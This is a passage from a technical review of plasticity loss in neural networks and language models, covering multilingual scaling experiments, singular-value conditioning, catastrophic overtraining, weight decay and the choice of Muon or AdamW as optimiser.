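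Giving every unit a trainable multiplier and offset improved the agent with the Parseval penalty, as did multiplying all the inputs by one trainable number. Both changes made the ordinary agent worse, so the extra parameters can't by themselves explain the benefit of Parseval regularisation. Loosening the penalty by applying it only within groups also made performance worse, which suggests that the poorer conditioning hurt the agent more than the added flexibility helped it.

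However, multipliers on individual units can undo some of the conditioning. If one unit's multiplier is 10 and another's is 1, the layer stretches one direction ten times as much as the other, even if its weight matrix is orthogonal. The measurements of stable rank and similarity cover only the weight matrix, so they would not show this imbalance.

Orthogonal weights are less restrictive with the sorting activation function that Rosseau and colleagues use. Networks that combine the two can approximate any function whose output never changes faster than its input, and an unconstrained last layer allows steeper functions. With ordinary activation functions, the penalty fails to preserve conditioning if it is too weak and interferes with the task if it is too strong, although AdamO worked well over a fairly broad range of strengths.

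A penalty applied throughout training can also slow learning. *FIRE* tested networks that trained on 10% of a set of images and then on all of it. Networks with the Parseval penalty or L2 Init converged more slowly than those whose singular values were equalised once, just before the new data arrived. The extra computation is a smaller concern. Parseval regularisation increased running time by 1.8% to 11.4% in tests by Chung and colleagues, and equalising the singular values once added less than 1%.

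It is less clear which weights to constrain in a transformer. For vision transformers, *FIRE* equalised the singular values only in the query and key matrices. Doing the same for the fully connected layers or the attention output brought no clear benefit and sometimes seemed to reduce performance.

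## Language models and training on unchanging data

Most of the evidence for drift comes from small networks that switched abruptly between unrelated tasks. Language models are much larger, and developers usually train them on one broad mixture of text before adapting them to particular uses. If long training also makes their weights harder to optimise from, these models could become harder to adapt.

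### Testing language models on Vietnamese

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token (a short piece of text). Each task consisted of 5 billion tokens in one language. The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in that order, then began again with English, for up to 48 cycles.

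After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. They chose Vietnamese because it is not closely related to the other languages. They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve on held-out Vietnamese text, so a lower score means faster learning.

Training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier for most of the models to learn, and the largest model's score improved by more than 1.5%. But every model's score eventually started to get worse, right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and only after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model.

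These effects are small. In the three smallest models, the language that came just before the Vietnamese test could change the score by about 2%. To find the turning points more precisely, the researchers added tests only after Chinese, German and Russian, which have similar effects on Vietnamese, and averaged every three consecutive scores.

| Parameters (millions) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 53 | 83 | 106 | 314 |
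|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks before decline | 6 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 118 |

They fitted a power law to these eight points:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tasks before learning starts to slow. Doubling the size of the model increases T by about 77%, and making it ten times larger multiplies T by 6.7. T therefore grows more slowly than P, and larger models begin to decline after fewer tokens per parameter.

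The evidence that growth is sublinear is not very strong. The exponent is only 1.7 standard errors below 1 (standard error 0.10), so proportional growth remains possible. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well, though it was much worse at predicting models left out of the fit. The researchers also trained the largest model with a learning rate a third of that used for the smallest. Smaller steps may themselves delay the decline, so the law may not describe the effect of size alone.

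The turning point is where a model's score stops improving, so a model past it might still learn Vietnamese faster than a freshly initialised one. In the extra tests, the researchers divided each score by the score from training on Vietnamese alone, but this does not move the turning point. The score also includes the loss at the start of the Vietnamese training, so it could get worse because the model starts from a higher loss, even if it then learns just as quickly.

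### How far the law extends

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the law predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model of about this size did worse after fine-tuning when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The agreement is only suggestive, because that study trained the model on an unchanging mixture of text and measured how well it performed after fine-tuning, not how fast it learned.

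The power law predicts 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, but that model would be 22 times larger than any in the fit. Even if the power law has the right form, the scatter of the eight points gives a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 34 trillion tokens. The straight line predicts 12.6 trillion. Another formula the researchers tried, in which T grows with the logarithm of P, predicts only 0.9 trillion.

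This uncertainty matters in practice. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, which is past the predicted turning point for a model of its size but well inside the interval. For a model with a trillion parameters, the law predicts a turning point at about 540 trillion tokens, but this number means very little because such a model would be more than 3,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

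### Decline without changes of task

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, so a model can lose plasticity without any abrupt change of task.

Mixing the languages may have slowed the decline. The 27-million-parameter model's score fell back to its level on the first Vietnamese test after 475 billion tokens when the languages were mixed, compared with 320 billion when they alternated. But the first test came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and 40 billion in the alternating run. Since the score improves early in training, the earlier test would give a weaker baseline, which could explain part of the difference.

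However, the training was unusually long for such small models. The 27-million-parameter model was trained on 475 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, compared with about 1,900 for Llama-3-8B. The learning rate also stayed constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers normally lower it during pretraining.

### Indicators inside the models

The researchers looked for signs of the decline in weight size, dormant units and attention, but none of these matched it consistently.

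In the 53-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights grew during the first seven cycles, while the Vietnamese score improved. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the score worsened.

Dormant units became more common in both of these models and were concentrated in particular layers. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the smaller model were dormant, as were nearly 80% in one layer of the larger model. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, the share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

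The researchers measured the entropy of each head's attention weights, which is ln k if the head divides its attention equally among k tokens. They called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, and "collapsed" if it was below 10%. At the text lengths they used, these thresholds correspond to equal attention to about 500 tokens and to two tokens, respectively. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter model. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model, but after it in the 12-million-parameter model.

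A collapsed head can also recover. The ninth layer of the 53-million-parameter model collapsed for several cycles, then returned to a wider spread of attention. The researchers did not report the rank of the weights, the tangent kernel or the Hessian, so it is unknown whether these models became ill-conditioned.

### The curse of singularities

*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) links falling stable rank in language models to sudden training failures. Its "singularities" are matrices in which a few directions dominate. The paper proposes a feedback loop:

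1. One direction is much larger than the others in the model's representations of text, even at the start of training.
2. The gradients for the query and key matrices are built from these representations, so updates mostly strengthen the same direction in the weights.
3. The largest singular value of the weights grows faster than the rest, which lowers their stable rank. The direction it stretches also turns towards the dominant direction of the representations.
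4. The layer's outputs become more dominated by one direction, and later layers receive them as inputs.
5. Larger singular values allow larger gradients, which makes a destructive step more likely.

The paper derives this loop for a single layer with no normalisation, no activation function in its feedforward part, and identical query and key matrices. The simplified gradient contains no term for the training targets, so the analysis can't show when a task would push the weights in another direction.

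Even in this simplified model, the stable rank of the weights falls only while it is above 1 + (S − 1)/φ², where S is the stable rank of the representations and φ is the cosine between the dominant directions of the weights and representations. If S is 10 and φ is 0.8, the fall stops at about 15.

The experiments fit this pattern. In BERT, a 12-layer language model, the stable rank of both weights and representations fell sharply early in training and then levelled off. This happened both at a learning rate of 0.0001, where training succeeded, and at 0.0002, where it failed, so low stable rank is not enough to cause failure. In the failed run, stable rank dropped sharply again around step 85,800, as the gradients spiked and the loss jumped from 4 to 7.

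The proposed remedy, Parametric Singularity Smoothing, acts when gradients are much larger than their recent average. It makes the largest singular values of each weight matrix more even without changing the singular vectors. On BERT at a learning rate of 0.0004, all three ordinary runs failed, while all three with smoothing succeeded. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two ordinary runs failed and two with smoothing succeeded at the same learning rate. Smoothing was active in less than 0.25% of steps, and it could also recover runs whose loss had already exploded.

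As with the similar repair tested by Ren and colleagues, the benefit could come from smaller singular values rather than more equal ones. Normalising the queries and keys prevented failure on BERT at the highest learning rate, but a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality did not. This suggests that limiting the size of the attention scores was at least as important as keeping the weights well conditioned.

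This kind of sudden failure differs from a gradual decline in trainability. The training loss explodes because a step is too large for the current weights, and the same weights might train well with smaller steps. The models tested on Vietnamese learned slightly less efficiently as training went on, but did not suddenly fail. The paper also tested BERT on six new language tasks. At a learning rate of 0.0001, where training succeeded with or without smoothing, accuracy was about the same either way. These tests measured final accuracy, not how quickly the model learned each task.

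### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning harder?

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an openly available language model, to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on instruction following and about 2% on general tests of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining".

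A worse score after fine-tuning can mean that the model failed to learn the new task or that it lost old abilities. Only the first is a loss of plasticity. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on the new task but also increased the damage to its older abilities.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the results. To rule this out, the researchers pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. They then fine-tuned a 30-million-parameter model on six datasets, again choosing the best learning rate for the new task each time. Very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task for two of the six datasets and performance on ordinary web text for four, so damage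 to old abilities was more common than difficulty with the new task. The two declines on new tasks might also reflect poorer generalisation rather than harder optimisation, since the tests used held-out data.

Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights also harmed the models more the longer they had trained. Springer and colleagues explain this using a network of two weight matrices applied in sequence, which learns one direction of the data at a time. Learning a direction of strength σ reduces the error by σ², but also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the matrices and γ is the size of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, this extra error is 0.5σ. Learning a direction of strength 2 reduces the total error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.1 increases it by 0.04. Late in training, only weak directions remain, so further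 training increases the noisy network's error.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* attributes the fragility to the falling learning rate, which lets the model enter sharper regions. In fine-tuning experiments on four models with about 1 billion parameters, higher learning rates damaged general abilities more, even among models with the same loss on the new task. The paper describes overtrained models as more prone to learn new features and forget old ones. On this account, overtrained models change too easily, which is almost the opposite of losing plasticity.

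Springer and colleagues did not see catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. This result is consistent with the law from the multilingual experiments, but it is also what we would expect if 7-billion-parameter models never have the problem.

### Weight decay and the choice of optimiser

The settings that give the best pretrained model don't always give the best model after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. For models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0, ten times the usual 0.1, gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3, although 0.1 gave a lower loss before fine-tuning.

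This fits the idea that limiting weight growth keeps a model adaptable. But Han and colleagues define plasticity as performance after fine-tuning, which also depends on what a model already knows and how well it generalises. They also found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting and changed the model's attention matrices and representations, so smaller weights may not fully explain the result.

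The choice of optimiser affects how unequal the singular values become. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared transformers over ten random seeds and found that Muon produced more even singular values than Adam from the start of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports the same difference throughout pretraining in the query, key and value matrices of a small language model.

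Muon seems to have this effect mainly because it limits the largest singular values of each update. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), normalising only the update's largest singular values was enough to keep those of the weights stable, though amplifying the small ones also helped the model learn. Similarly, when Kastner and colleagues clipped the weights directly, lowering the large singular values helped much more than raising the small ones.

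Muon's advantage over AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, depends on the task. According to *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), the stable rank of a small language model collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, which also reached a lower loss. In a small image transformer of matching design, AdamW's stable rank did not collapse, and AdamW did better than Muon. More even singular values may be useful only when a task needs many directions.

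They also don't guarantee that a model will adapt well. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times. They compared how well the models learned a new task and how much they forgot, over a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates. Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. Muon's models also balanced learning and forgetting better after short pretraining, but AdamW's did better after longer pretraining. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest.

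Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Muon models with both Muon and AdamW, so a mismatch between optimisers can't easily explain the reversal. They suggest that the reversal depends on how many standard deviations the correct next token's score is above the average score of the wrong tokens. If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, this ratio is 3. A prediction with a higher ratio is more likely to survive changes to the model. The Muon models had the higher ratio after short pretraining, but the AdamW models had the higher ratio after long pretraining.

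The most relevant comparison for the drift hypothesis is how well each model learned the new task. After longer pretraining, models trained with AdamW could reach a lower loss on the new task while forgetting less, although other work suggests their singular values were probably less even. The spread of singular values is therefore a poor guide to which pretrained model to fine-tune.

### Low-rank training and factor imbalance

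Some developers save memory by replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices, A and B. Low-rank models, which are trained under constraints like this one, can predict text almost as well as ordinary models, but Shivagunde and colleagues found that their loss responds differently to changes in the weights. At 350 million parameters, moving the weights in random directions raised the loss more steeply for the ordinary model than for most low-rank models, but moving each matrix along its largest singular direction raised it more steeply for most of the low-rank models.

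*Factor Imbalance and Plasticity Loss in Low-Rank Factorized Networks* reports that fully connected networks built from pairs of thin matrices, which limit the rank of the weights, adapted worse to later tasks than networks with full matrices. It did not test language models. Freezing one matrix in each pair substantially changed the pattern of decline, even though the limit on rank stayed in place. That limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, and how the two matrices change together must also matter.

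The paper links the decline to an imbalance between the two matrices, which it measures by comparing their Gram matrices. These contain the dot products between the columns of A and between the rows of B. If A and B are single numbers, the imbalance is the difference between their squares. The weights (10, 0.1) compute the same function as the balanced weights (1, 1), but their imbalance is about 100 and the loss is about fifty times as sharp. Penalising the imbalance partly restored plasticity, which is some evidence that the imbalance contributes to the decline.

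### What is missing for the largest models

Researchers repeatedly tested language models with up to 314 million parameters on Vietnamese, but only those with up to 27 million were trained on unchanging data. The fine-tuning experiments included models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they measured final performance and forgetting, not how quickly the models could lower their training loss on a new task. None of this work combined a test of that speed with measurements of the tangent kernel or the Hessian in models as large as the leading commercial ones.

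A good test would be to take checkpoints from throughout pretraining, reset the optimiser, choose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, and compare how quickly the checkpoints and a freshly initialised model learn the same new data. Choosing the learning rate separately would show whether the weights had become harder to train from or just needed a different step size. Researchers could already do this with the public checkpoints of 7-billion-parameter models such as OLMo-2.
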